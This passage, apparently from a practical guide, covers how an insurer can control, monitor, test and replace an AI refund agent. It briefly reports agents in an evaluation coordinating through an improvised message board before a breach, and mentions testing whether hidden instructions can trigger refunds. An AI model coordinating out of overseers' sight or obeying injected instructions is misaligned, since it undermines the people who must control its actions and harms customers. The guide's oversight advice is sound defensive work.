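The insurer needs to decide these responses beforehand because people tend to find reasons to carry on. A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, more than three weeks before the company disclosed the Hugging Face breach. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), responders traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board, but on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. At Anthropic, reviewers dismissed some correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms. A written stop rule wouldn't have guaranteed a better decision in either case, but it would have required whoever wanted to continue to justify doing so.

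An insurer that uses an AI agent to issue refunds should let any clerk stop the refund tool without asking permission. Stopping the tool should cancel the agent's payment key, because a message asking the agent to stop works only if the agent obeys it. If the payment service holds each refund for two hours before sending it, the insurer can also cancel refunds the agent has already requested.

Stopping everything is expensive, so the insurer needs options short of a full shutdown. Saul (2026), who runs an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, recommends drawing up a decision tree in advance that shows what an organisation can isolate without breaking its operations, and what it would cost to do nothing. For example, the insurer could switch off payments but keep the drafts. It would then need about 13 hours of clerks' time a day to pay the refunds, and at least one person who still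 knew how to do it.

A drill will show whether that is realistic. One morning each quarter, a manager can stop the tool without warning, time how long payments take to stop, and see whether the clerks get through the post. The agencies also recommend checking that the monitoring works, so the drill should include a fake wrong payment to test whether it sets off an alarm. According to Johnson, the agencies caution against relying only on other AI systems to watch an agent. The insurer can have a model read the logs, but an ordinary program should compare the ledger with the bank statement every morning.

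After a real incident, the insurer should save the letter, the agent's log, the prompt and the exact model version before anybody changes anything. Customers and banks need a phone number or address for reporting wrong payments, since in two of Anthropic's cases the affected organisations didn't know anything had happened until Anthropic told them.

The agencies advise verifying and strengthening containment before an agent resumes work, and they want senior managers to decide whether to restart it after hearing the risks. For the insurer, that means finding the cause, rerunning the tests that cover it and trying again to break the payment limits. If nobody can find the cause, the manager can restart the tool with a limit of $2,000 per 24 hours and have clerks check every refund for the first week.

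## Detecting model changes and replacing a model

The payment limits apply whichever model requests the refund, but the insurer's test results may not apply after a change to the system. They cover one model, served in one way, with one prompt, on one year's letters, and any of these can change while the assistant keeps the same name. *Drift* is a change over time in how a deployed system behaves, and the remedy depends on the cause.

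### Four causes of drift

The supplier may have put a new model version behind an old name. In August 2026, a month after launching GPT-5.6, OpenAI updated it and issued a new safety document for the update.

The supplier can also change how a model runs, or change a default setting, without replacing the model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows how much settings can matter. GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on the benchmark's puzzle games until OpenAI let it keep its earlier reasoning and switched on compaction, which condenses a long history. It then solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first.

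Sometimes the insurer has caused the change, for example by adding a line to the prompt or by renaming a field in the policy database, which makes the agent's lookups come back empty.

The mix of letters can change too. Suppose the assistant handles 92% of ordinary letters correctly but only 80% of storm claims. If a bad winter raises storm claims from 5% to 40% of the letters, overall accuracy falls from 91% to 87% even though the system hasn't changed.

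### Faults that suppliers found in their own service

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the complaints to three faults in the software that serves the models. From 5 August, a routing error sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. A routine change on 29 August made the error far more common, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. The second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third, a compiler bug, sometimes discarded the most probable next token.

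The rate of misrouting depended on where a customer bought the model. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Routing was also "sticky", so a customer who reached a wrong server tended to return to it. A test could therefore pass while live letters went to a faulty server.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Also, misrouting 0.8% of requests would lower a score of 90% by only 0.7 points, even if every misrouted request failed. Users commonly suspect Anthropic of reducing quality to cope with demand. Anthropic denies ever doing this, but outsiders can't check.

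The complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026 also had causes outside the trained network. Besides the brevity instruction and the lower default effort, Anthropic found a bug in a change meant to make old sessions quicker to resume. When a user returned after more than an hour, the software was supposed to clear the model's older reasoning once, but it did so again on every later turn, so the agent increasingly acted without a record of its reasons. The bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and Anthropic took more than a week to find it.

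The three problems did not affect customers who called the same models directly, without Claude Code or Anthropic's other agent software. The bug still matters to the insurer because its refund agent may wait two hours for a clerk's approval and then resume. A test that runs each letter straight through would miss that pause, so a few of the test letters should include a pause.

### What fixing a version guarantees

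Some suppliers let customers request an exact version, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, instead of a general name such as gpt-5. This should keep the trained network the same until the supplier retires it. The serving software can still change, and so can the default for any setting the insurer leaves blank. A customer who had fixed the version of Sonnet 4 in August 2025 could still have had requests sent to the wrong server.

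The insurer should therefore state its settings, including reasoning effort, in every request. It should also log the version name returned with each reply, if the supplier provides one.

### Daily scores from outside

Outsiders can look for drift by asking a model the same questions every day. GardenBench, built by Cummins-Mburu and colleagues, does this for about $50 a run. Its 11 suites contain just over 100 questions on everyday tasks such as naming a bird in a photograph or reading a transit map. The published results run from 17 to 31 August 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol beat GPT-5.5 on 17 August but lost to it on 23 and 26 August, and the researchers cite such reversals as support for daily testing.

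Chance could explain all of that reordering. Over the fortnight, the two models averaged 73% and 72%. The questions stay the same, so day-to-day noise comes from the models answering the same question inconsistently. Suppose each model has an even chance of correctly answering each of a tenth of the 102 questions, and gives the same result every day on the rest. The standard error is then 1.6 points for one day's score and 2.2 points for the gap between two models. A model that was truly one point better would score lower on roughly a third of days.

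The scores of DeepSeek's two models seemed to fluctuate most, but these models can't process images and so answered only 35 of the questions, which alone would make their scores about 1.7 times as variable. The marking also adds noise. A reply that takes more than five minutes counts as a failure, so slow service from the supplier makes a model look less able.

The paper gives no error bars. It also doesn't make clear how often the leading models were tested. Its schedule lists GPT-5.5 as weekly, but the model's 9.63% on nine bookshelf questions equals 13 right answers out of 135, which is fifteen days of daily testing. Running the whole set five times on one day would cost about $250 and show how much scores vary when nothing has changed. If scores vary as much within a day as between days, there is no sign of drift.

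In an earlier trial, GPT-5.6 Sol reached its highest score on 26 July and dropped the next day. OpenAI announced changes to the model on 29 July. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues suggest that the drop and the changes are connected. However, a record high is usually followed by a lower score, and OpenAI announced the changes as improvements.

In July 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime. When they tested composite numbers, they found that the March version called nearly everything prime and the June version called nearly everything composite. This change in the model's habitual answer is poor evidence that it had lost an ability.

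Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers, and accuracy still fell, from 84% to 51%. On a test that is half primes, a model would get about 51% by always giving the same answer. They had also reported that much less of GPT-4's code ran as submitted. The critics traced this to formatting marks that the June version put around its code, because the test tried to run those marks as part of the program. The code may have been as good as before, but a customer whose software ran the replies automatically would still have had a broken product, so a change in a model's behavior can matter as much as a change in its ability.

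### An alarm that isn't always ringing

The insurer can monitor sorting with little extra work, because clerks already move misplaced letters to the right queue. Each working day, a program takes 100 letters that clerks have finished with and counts how many the assistant had sorted correctly. The usual score is 90.

An alarm with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 1.5 false alarms in 30 days. Since scores come in whole letters, the closest rule under 5% is to sound the alarm at 84 or fewer, which gives a rate of 4%, or 1.2 false alarms in 30 days. If accuracy really falls to 85%, this alarm has only a 43% chance of going off on a given day.

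| Rule | False alarms in 30 working days | Average time to notice a fall to 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 84 or fewer on one day | 1.2 | 2.3 working days |
| 84 or fewer on two days in a row | 0.05 | 7.7 working days |
| 438 or fewer out of 500 in a week | 0.3 | 5.2 working days, if the fall starts on a Monday |
| Running total of shortfalls | About 0.05 | About 5 working days |

Requiring two alarms in a row eliminates nearly all false alarms, but it has only a 48% chance of catching the fall within the first week, compared with 96% for the weekly check. With the weekly check, however, a collapse on Monday morning goes unnoticed until Friday.

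The running total does better than either. Each day, the program adds 87.5 minus that day's score, never lets the total drop below zero, and sounds the alarm when the total reaches 10. Factories have used this method, known as CUSUM, since the 1950s. It is faster than the two-day rule because it counts a score of 85, which the two-day rule ignores, as some evidence of a decline. A drop to 70% would usually trigger the alarm the same day.

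These figures assume different letters every day. To detect a change on the supplier's side, the insurer should also run the same old letters daily, and its 100 tuning letters are enough for this. Suppose the assistant always gets 85 of them right and five wrong, and has an even chance on each of the other ten. Its average score is still 90, but the scores vary much less. An alarm set to go off at 87 or fewer would go off falsely on 5.5% of days. If a fault made the assistant get five of the 85 wrong, the alarm would have a 95% chance of going off on the first day. This check will miss any fault that affects none of the 100 letters, so the insurer needs the check on new letters too.

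### Finding the cause

When an alarm persists, the insurer can rerun the old letters with the prompt and tools saved from the last good week.

| Old letters, present prompt and tools | Old letters, saved prompt and tools | New letters | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | Normal | Worse | The insurer's own recent changes |
| Worse | Worse | Worse | The supplier's model, serving software or default settings |
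| Normal | Normal | Worse | The letters |

If the supplier seems to be responsible, the logged version name may show that the model has changed. If the name is the same, the insurer can send the old letters to the same version on another company's servers. A normal score there suggests that the supplier's serving software caused the problem. If only one company offers the model, the insurer may never learn whether the model or the serving software was the cause. It can still send the supplier examples from the tuning set and switch to another model in the meantime.

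If the letters have changed, rolling back the model won't help. A clerk should read the new failures and add some to the test set. The insurer may have to send storm claims to people until the assistant handles them better.

### How much notice suppliers give

An insurer that fixes a model version will eventually reach its retirement date, which teams that change models every few weeks seldom have to worry about. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, at least three months for specialised variants, and perhaps two weeks for preview models, unless safety or compliance requires a faster exit. GPT-5 got six months' notice and shuts down on 11 December 2026. GPT-4.1 is getting only three months, from 14 October to 14 January, so the insurer should plan by the dates OpenAI lists for each model and not by the general policy. A program can check a model's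 shutdown date every morning through OpenAI's interface.

In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. On 23 November 2026, it announced that Claude Opus 4.5 would retire on 22 January 2027, exactly 60 days later. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they run, and Google has a separate schedule for its Gemini models.

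Suppliers withdraw tools as well as models. OpenAI set 30 November as the shutdown date for its evaluation product and its stored prompts. An insurer that keeps its letters and prompts in its own plain files does not need to export them before the shutdown.

### Replacing a model step by step

Suppose the insurer uses Opus 4.5 and received the November notice. GitLab's *Model Migration Process*, an internal guide from a company that builds other suppliers' models into its programming platform, allows one to two weeks for a simple update from the same supplier. It allows one to two months for a new supplier or a version that breaks existing software. GitLab also aims to finish at least two to four weeks before the cutoff. With 60 days' notice and a four-week margin, the insurer has only 32 days for the work, too few for a two-month migration. An insurer that might change supplier therefore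 has to start looking before any notice arrives.

For a move to Claude Opus 5.5, the replacement Anthropic recommends, a two-week margin leaves room for this calendar:

| Dates | Step |
|---|---|
| 23 November to 4 December | Regression test and prompt adjustment |
| 7 to 18 December | Parallel running |
| 21 December to 8 January | Staged release |
| 8 to 22 January | The new model does all the work and the old one stays available |
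| After 22 January | A different model serves as the fallback |

A **regression test** repeats earlier tests after a change to find what has become worse. The insurer runs both models on the 400 reporting letters and compares their results for each type of letter.

| Type of letter | Number | Old model right | New model right |
|---|---|---|---|
| General enquiries | 160 | 146 | 156 |
| Claims | 100 | 92 | 94 |
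| Cancellations | 60 | 54 | 52 |
| Urgent letters | 80 | 68 | 62 |
| All | 400 | 360 | 364 |

The new model scores higher overall but gets six fewer urgent letters right, and mistakes on those are expensive. Suppose it fails nine that the old model got right and fixes three. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 15% of the time if the models were equally good on urgent letters, so this result doesn't establish that the new one is worse. The insurer should run the new model on the nine letters several more times and have a clerk read the drafts. If the drafts all miss the same kind of deadline, the fault is real even if the difference in scores isn't statistically significant. The insurer also has to retest the controls that depend on the model, such as filters and clerks' review.

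**Prompt adjustment.** The old prompt contains corrections for the old model's habits, and some of these may make the new model perform worse. The insurer should tune a new prompt on its 100 tuning letters, give it its own version number and store it with the new model's name. When GitLab moved from Claude 3.5 to 3.7, it created version 2.0.0 of its prompt and left the earlier version in place. Some requests may also fail. For example, Claude models from 4.7 onwards reject any temperature setting other than the default, and Anthropic's October 2026 interface rejects the setting altogether.

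If the new prompt fixes the problem with urgent letters, the insurer should confirm this on new ones, because it has already seen the results on the reporting set.

In **parallel running**, both models receive each day's letters, but only the old model's replies and payments go out. About 800 refund letters arrive in two weeks. If the models disagree on 13% of them, clerks have roughly 104 pairs to compare. Clerks should also check a few letters on which the models agree, since both may be wrong.

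**Staged release.** GitLab gradually increases the share of users who get the new model, using a switch called a *feature flag* to set that share. The insurer should assign each customer, rather than each letter, to a model, so that nobody gets replies from two models about one claim. Cases in progress can stay with the old model until they close.

A small first stage detects only large faults. If the new model gets 5% of 80 refunds a day, it handles 40 in two weeks. Even if it gets all 40 right, its error rate could be as high as about 7.5%, by the rule of three. This stage is mainly useful for finding problems that parallel running can't reveal, such as customers writing back because they didn't understand the reply. If a few days pass without serious trouble, the insurer can move on to 25%.

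**Rollback.** Until 22 January, the insurer can turn off the flag and return to Opus 4.5. After that, turning it off would make every request fail, because the model will no longer exist. The insurer therefore needs to set the flag to return to a different fallback, preferably a model from another supplier or an open-weight model it has downloaded. The fallback needs its own prompt and a recent pass on the test letters, and it should handle a few real letters every month so that the insurer discovers an expired password or changed interface early. If no fallback is good enough to pay refunds, the model can draft replies while clerks make the payments.

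This kind of fallback also covers a sudden loss of access, as happened with Claude Fable 5 three days after its release. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity for a model past its shutdown date, but the insurer would need to get that agreement in writing beforehand.

### Fixed, newest or self-hosted

The best argument for a fixed version is that the insurer's evidence still applies to the model it uses. The insurer can finish an investigation, or explain a decision from last March, knowing which model made it. It can also choose when to switch, within the supplier's deadline. But when it does switch, it has to jump several versions at once, and may have to change the prompt, the request format and the clerks' habits together.

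There is also a reasonable case for always taking the newest model, since each step is small, the team stays practised at switching, and improvements arrive early. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) advertises GPT-5.6 Terra as equal to GPT-5.5 on intelligence benchmarks at half the price. For a team whose users spot and correct mistakes themselves, waiting months for such a saving makes little sense. An insurer, however, would have to repeat the regression test every few weeks and calculate separately whether each switch repays its cost. Either way, it should avoid a general name that moves to a new model automatically, because customers would then receive the new model's output before the insurer had tried it on the test letters.

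Of these policies, only hosting an open-weight model ensures that the old model can't be withdrawn. The insurer can keep the network, the serving software and the settings together for as long as it has machines to run them, so it can always roll back. It can also keep customers' letters on its own computers. But it has to serve the model itself, which went wrong at Anthropic in 2025, and it has far fewer engineers than Anthropic. Security updates will also still force it to change some of the software.

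Renting an open-weight model from a hosting company gives up part of that advantage. DigitalOcean gives customers only 14 days' notice before retiring a hosted model. But anyone with a copy of the model can move it to another host, which isn't possible with Opus 4.5.

The insurer should keep its main model on a fixed version, test a replacement every quarter, and keep a downloaded open-weight model as the fallback if one passes its tests. With quarterly tests, it will usually have a recently tested candidate when a 60-day notice arrives.

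## Deciding how much to spend and commit

A quarterly test will sometimes find a better model than the one the insurer uses, but switching takes weeks of staff time. Before paying for a switch, or for the assistant at all, the insurer needs to estimate what it would save. Most of the figures it will hear come from other organisations, and many come from companies that sell AI.

### How to read a claim of savings

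If a supplier tells the insurer that companies using its assistant answer letters 40% faster, the insurer should ask what the supplier compared, who chose the tasks, whether anybody measured the time, and who paid for the study. Comparing this year with last year credits the assistant with the effects of everything else that changed. Counting letters sent per hour is also risky, because unclear replies make policyholders write again, and answering those extra letters raises the count.

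METR's trial with programmers is a good model because the answers to these questions are all public. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, paid 16 programmers $150 an hour to do 246 real tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The programmers chose the tasks before a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI on each one. Fixing the tasks first matters because AI can make code longer or split one job into several, which raises measured output even when no more work gets done.

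With AI, the tasks took 19% longer. The programmers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut the time by 20%, even though they had recorded the task times themselves. If the insurer just asks its clerks how much time the assistant saves, their answers could be wrong in the same way.

The trial tested experts working on code they knew well, mostly with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and the paper warned that later models might speed up the same people. In February, METR (2026) published results from a second experiment with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new programmers took 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more).

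METR calls these results unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, and people running several agents at once found it hard to record how long each task took. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, puts the speed-up at between 5% and 25% depending on the context, but its author deliberately chose some assumptions that favour large gains.

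In a spring survey by METR (2026), AI users estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered the first trial.

Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted that AI would cut the time taken in the first trial by nearly 40%, but in early 2025 it slowed the work by 19%. A year later, that slowdown was also a poor guide to AI's effect. The insurer should run its own comparison early, before its clerks also refuse to work without the assistant, by randomly assigning letters to be answered with or without it.

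### The claim that 95% of pilots fail

In August 2025, newspapers reported that 95% of corporate AI pilots were failing, and investors sold technology shares. The figure came from *The GenAI Divide*, a report by the NANDA initiative at MIT's Media Lab. Fortune (2025) pointed out that investors had not interpreted the research quite correctly.

The MIT NANDA report uses its 95% and 5% figures in several ways. It says in one sentence that 95% of organisations get no return from generative AI, in another that 5% of pilots earn millions, and on a later page that 5% of custom tools reach production. Its chart shows about 20% of organisations piloting such a tool and 5% putting one into use, which would mean that a quarter of those that ran a pilot went on to use the tool. Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) argues that the 95% figure doesn't follow from the data,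 and quotes the Wharton professor Kevin Werbach asking NANDA to release the full data or retract the report.

BigDATAwire objects that the report counted a pilot as a failure if it brought no sustained gain in profit, even if it helped in other ways. The evidence was 52 interviews and about 150 survey responses collected at four conferences, which is too little to give a failure rate for companies in general. NANDA, which produced the report, also develops infrastructure for networks of AI agents, so it had some interest in finding existing tools inadequate.

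Many pilots probably lost money in 2025, but the report doesn't show how many, and a buyer in December 2026 would be choosing among different models anyway.

### What payroll records show

The best evidence from 2026 on what happens to firms that adopt AI comes from *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), which uses monthly records of every wage payment in Denmark. It compares employment at each firm that first reported using AI in 2023 with that firm's trend in 2021 and 2022. By late 2025, employment at these firms was about 11% below trend relative to similar firms that didn't use AI. The whole gap came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which hired fewer people but didn't lay off more.

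The researchers don't claim that AI caused this, since a firm may adopt AI and slow its hiring as part of the same plan. A smaller payroll also doesn't prove that AI was profitable, and about half of the adopters said it had not been so yet.

*We can finally say AI isn't killing jobs* (Kharazian, 2026) found the opposite among more than 21,000 American firms. Those that spent heavily on AI increased their headcount by about 10% over the next two years. The study comes from Ramp, which sells spending software to such firms. The adopters were also already growing faster than other firms. Both results could be right, because a venture-backed company that can afford both AI and new staff has little in common with a small Danish firm.

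In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found no widespread job losses across the United States in payroll data up to June 2026. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed work. They describe their findings as early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused.

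Surveys of managers are less alarming. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries for *Firm Data on AI*, and more than 90% reported no measurable effect on employment, according to People Matters' *90% of firms see no measurable AI impact on productivity or jobs*. This may be partly because the effect is hard to detect. When Bonin and colleagues repeated their analysis with the same firms' annual accounts, the results were consistent with an effect anywhere from about −8% to +5%.

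This evidence suggests leaving job cuts out of the business case until the assistant has been running for some time, but it doesn't show how much the insurer would save on letters.

### The cost of an acceptable result

The Remote Labor Index tests whether an agent can deliver a finished piece of paid work, which is closer to what a buyer would purchase. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, worth more than $140,000 in total. The projects average about 25 hours and $583 each. People compare each result with the one a professional produced, and the score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

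When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, about twice the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra (Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*). The United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* had reported, based on the first results, that agents fail at 97% of real remote work, which was accurate at the time but wrong within a year.

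A client can turn the score into a price:

cost per acceptable result = (cost of one attempt + cost of checking it)/share accepted.

The testers allowed Fable 5 up to $150 a project. If checking the work costs another $50, then at a 15.8% success rate each acceptable result costs up to about $1,270 ($200/0.158), more than twice the average professional's fee of $583. At a 41.3% success rate, the same calculation gives about $480. A client who tries the agent first and hires a professional whenever it fails saves money on average if the agent succeeds on more than about 34% of projects ($200/$583). On these assumptions, trying the agent first would have lost money in July but saved money by November.

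The client has to check the work. In one project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was malformed. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it to agree with human graders on older models, but the judge scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, while people scored it at 6.3%. A business case that relies on a judge like that would overstate the benefit almost threefold.

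A high score also doesn't mean that an agent can do a whole job. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee.

### Whether the insurer should switch

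The insurer handles 10,000 letters a month. A clerk's review costs $1 a letter, and each error costs $6 on average, including corrections and occasional complaints. The insurer's current model costs $0.05 a letter and gets 85% right, while the new one costs $0.20 and gets 88% right.

| Cost per letter | Present model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Model | $0.05 | $0.20 |
| Review | $1.00 | $1.00 |
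| Errors | 15% × $6 = $0.90 | 12% × $6 = $0.72 |
| Total | $1.95 | $1.92 |

The new model costs four times as much but lowers the insurer's total cost by $0.03 a letter, or $300 a month. If the migration costs $6,000 in staff time, the insurer needs 20 months to recover it. On Vercel's gateway, models have a half-life of six weeks. Even an organisation that never switches voluntarily would have had GPT-5 for only 16 months, from August 2025 until its shutdown this month.

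The 3-point gain is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to +6.5 points. If *d* is the true gain as a fraction, the monthly saving is

10,000 × ($6*d* − $0.15).

| True gain in accuracy | Monthly saving | Time to repay $6,000 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 points | −$1,800 | Never |
| 2.5 points | $0 | Never |
| 3 points | $300 | 20 months |
| 5 points | $1,500 | 4 months |
| 6.5 points | $2,400 | 2.5 months |

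If the insurer had no opinion before the test, the new model has about a 39% chance of costing more each month than the old one, and the switch has only about a 26% chance of paying for itself within six months.

A more precise test wouldn't help much. The extra 725 letters needed to detect a 3-point gain reliably would take clerks about 240 hours. At $20 an hour, that is $4,800, more than the switch's expected first-year savings of $3,600.

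The result depends just as much on the cost of an error, which is partly a guess. At $5 an error the saving disappears, and at $7 it doubles to $600 a month. The $6 average also applies to both models only if they make the same kinds of mistakes. One extra wrong reply a month to an urgent letter would cost $500, more than the $300 saving.

The insurer should therefore keep its present model for now and recalculate when something changes. If the new model's price halved to $0.10 a letter, the insurer would save $1,300 a month and the switch would pay for itself in under five months. Once the supplier announces the old model's retirement, the insurer has to pay for a migration whichever replacement it chooses, so the $6,000 is no longer a reason to avoid the better model.

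Review is the largest item in both columns, and a better model won't reduce it as long as clerks read every draft. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports the same bottleneck at the supplier. Output per person rose as staff adopted AI tools, but reading everything their agents produced would take even non-technical employees half their working week. The company was studying its own product, though this finding is unfavorable to it.

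Skipping review on half the letters would save the insurer $5,000 a month in review costs, far more than the better model would save. But with 12% of drafts wrong, skipping review lowers total costs only if a missed error costs less than about $8.30 more than a caught one ($1 saved per letter / 0.12). This may be true of general enquiries, but not of cancellations. The insurer would probably get a better return from spending money to find out which letters are safe to send without review than from paying for three more points of accuracy.

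### What keeps its value when the model changes

The insurer's test letters are a good investment because they work with any model. Agreeing on the outcomes took 167 hours, or about $3,300. If the insurer uses the letters every quarter for three years, that comes to less than $300 a test, plus some upkeep. Clean policy records will help the next model as much as this one, and the payment limits don't depend on the model.

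Staff skills also last, if the staff stay. *Canaries in the Gold Mine* (Babina, He and Jiang, 2026) traces firms' productivity gains from AI to durable, firm-specific knowledge that people acquire by doing the work. In a randomised experiment reported in *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026), AI narrowed the performance gap between more and less educated people, but differences remained when they worked without it. A clerk who writes excellent letters with the assistant may still need practice writing them alone, and the insurer will depend on that ability whenever the assistant is down.

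Prompts tuned to one model lose much of their value when the insurer switches models, so it should put its business rules in a separate document and keep model-specific corrections short.

Long fixed-price contracts can lose value even faster. Suppose a supplier offers 20% off today's price for a two-year commitment. If market prices fall by 2% a month, the insurer would pay about the same over two years without the contract. If they fall faster, the contract would cost more than paying market prices. The average price per token on OpenRouter fell 84% between early January and late November 2026. Much of that probably came from customers switching to cheaper models, which a customer tied to one model can't do. Even among expensive models, Anthropic priced Fable 5.2 at 20% less per token than Fable 5.1.

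Prices also sometimes rise, as they did on Vercel's gateway in May. A contract that caps the price and passes on any cuts protects the insurer.

### When a supplier withdraws a model or fails

The shortest interruptions are the most common. About 3.5% of requests on Vercel's gateway succeed only after it sends them to a second provider, because the first was overloaded, slow or broken. The insurer's letters can wait an hour, so retrying will usually be enough.

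A model can be withdrawn for weeks, as Fable 5 was in June. The US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for foreign nationals only, but Anthropic had to disable the model for every customer to comply, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic's other models kept working. No contract could have kept Fable 5 running, but a customer with a tested fallback could have resumed work the next morning.

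A provider's insolvency puts the customer's data at risk as well as the service. The chatbot company Character.AI, for example, went bankrupt in 2026.

If the insurer's supplier became insolvent, whoever took charge of it would try to raise money for creditors and might sell the business, including the customer data it stores. The assistant might keep working throughout while sending letters from the insurer's customers to a company the insurer never chose.

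The insurer can guard against some of these risks with contract terms. These are the most useful ones:

| Contract term | Why it helps |
|---|---|
| At least 90 days' notice before a model's retirement | A change of supplier can take two months, and the insurer needs a margin |
| Any committed spending applies to all the supplier's models | The insurer can move to a cheaper or newer one |
| A cap on price rises, and automatic price cuts | It doesn't have to predict the market |
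| Monthly payment in arrears | A customer who has prepaid usually has to queue with the other unsecured creditors |
| Release from minimum payments while a model is unavailable | It doesn't pay for two suppliers at once |
| The right to leave for any reason at 30 days' notice | It can go at the first signs of trouble |
| No training on letters, deletion after a fixed period, and no transfer to a buyer without consent | Little data is left for anyone to sell |

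A customer's right to end the contract has to take effect before the vendor files for bankruptcy, because US courts generally won't enforce a clause that ends a contract merely because one side has filed. Having the vendor delete data during the contract is safer than relying on a promise to delete it at the end, since an insolvent vendor may have nobody left to do it.

The insurer won't get all of these terms. It pays $500 a month for its present model, and OpenAI and Anthropic get most of their revenue from about 1% of businesses, so it will mostly choose between standard contracts. Some conditions come with the model. For example, Anthropic keeps data from its Fable models for 30 days by default to monitor safety. If the insurer can't shorten the storage period, it can send less personal data by having its harness replace names and policy numbers with codes before each request and restore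 them in the reply.

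## Using standards, laws and audits that are still being written

The insurer spends $500 a month, too little to negotiate much with a supplier, so it would benefit from official rules on what counts as adequate testing and who is responsible for mistakes. As of December 2026, much of the official guidance is still in draft, and nearly all of it is voluntary. The laws are further along, but most of their requirements apply to the companies that build models.

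### The main documents and their status

Most of the guidance comes from NIST, the US standards agency. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft manual, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science built its July guide on that draft. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is broader, covering any kind of AI in any industry, and NIST (2026) has just released a draft of its successor. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced another draft in November. Uplift is the extra ability people get from using AI, compared with, say, only an internet search.

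| Document | Status | What it asks of a user |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | Draft; comments closed on 31 March 2026 | Define the objective and choose benchmarks, run the tests, analyse and report the results |
| International Network's guide | Published in July 2026 | Define what to measure, choose existing tests that measure it, and run them in a repeatable way |
| AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 | In use since 2023, under revision | Assign responsibility, work out whom the system affects, measure the risks and act on them |
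| Framework 2.0 | Draft of 9 December 2026, open for comment | Sort the work under the same four headings |
| NIST SP 2400-801, on uplift | Draft; comments open until 22 February 2027 | For now, comment on proposed practices for measuring uplift |

As of 5 December, NIST's list of AI news still included no final version of AI 800-2. If Vercel's six-week half-life had held, less than 1% of traffic would still run on models that were available when the draft came out. With the slower half-life of eleven weeks, about 6% would. Advice on defining an objective doesn't go out of date that fast, but a reader should check anything in the draft that depends on how models behave.

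Anyone searching for these documents also needs to know the new names. Since the US government began calling AI "super intelligence", NIST has started a new numbering series for drafts such as the one on uplift, and the center responsible for it has changed its name from CAISI to CAISSI.

The International Network began in November 2024 as a group of government AI safety institutes. Its members are nine countries and the European Union. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), members met industry representatives in San Diego in December 2025 and published a first list of agreed practices and open questions in February.

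The guide that followed, *Best Practice*, is for outside testers who use existing automated tests. It leaves out building new tests, interpreting results, testing agents and attacking a system's safeguards. Those four tasks make up most of the insurer's work. The International Network notes that many of the guide's practices also suit agents, and refers readers elsewhere for the rest, including to the unfinished AI 800-2 and to Rabanser and colleagues' paper on reliability. The insurer could follow the guide when it runs a public benchmark on its shortlist, but not when it tests whether a hidden instruction can trigger a refund.

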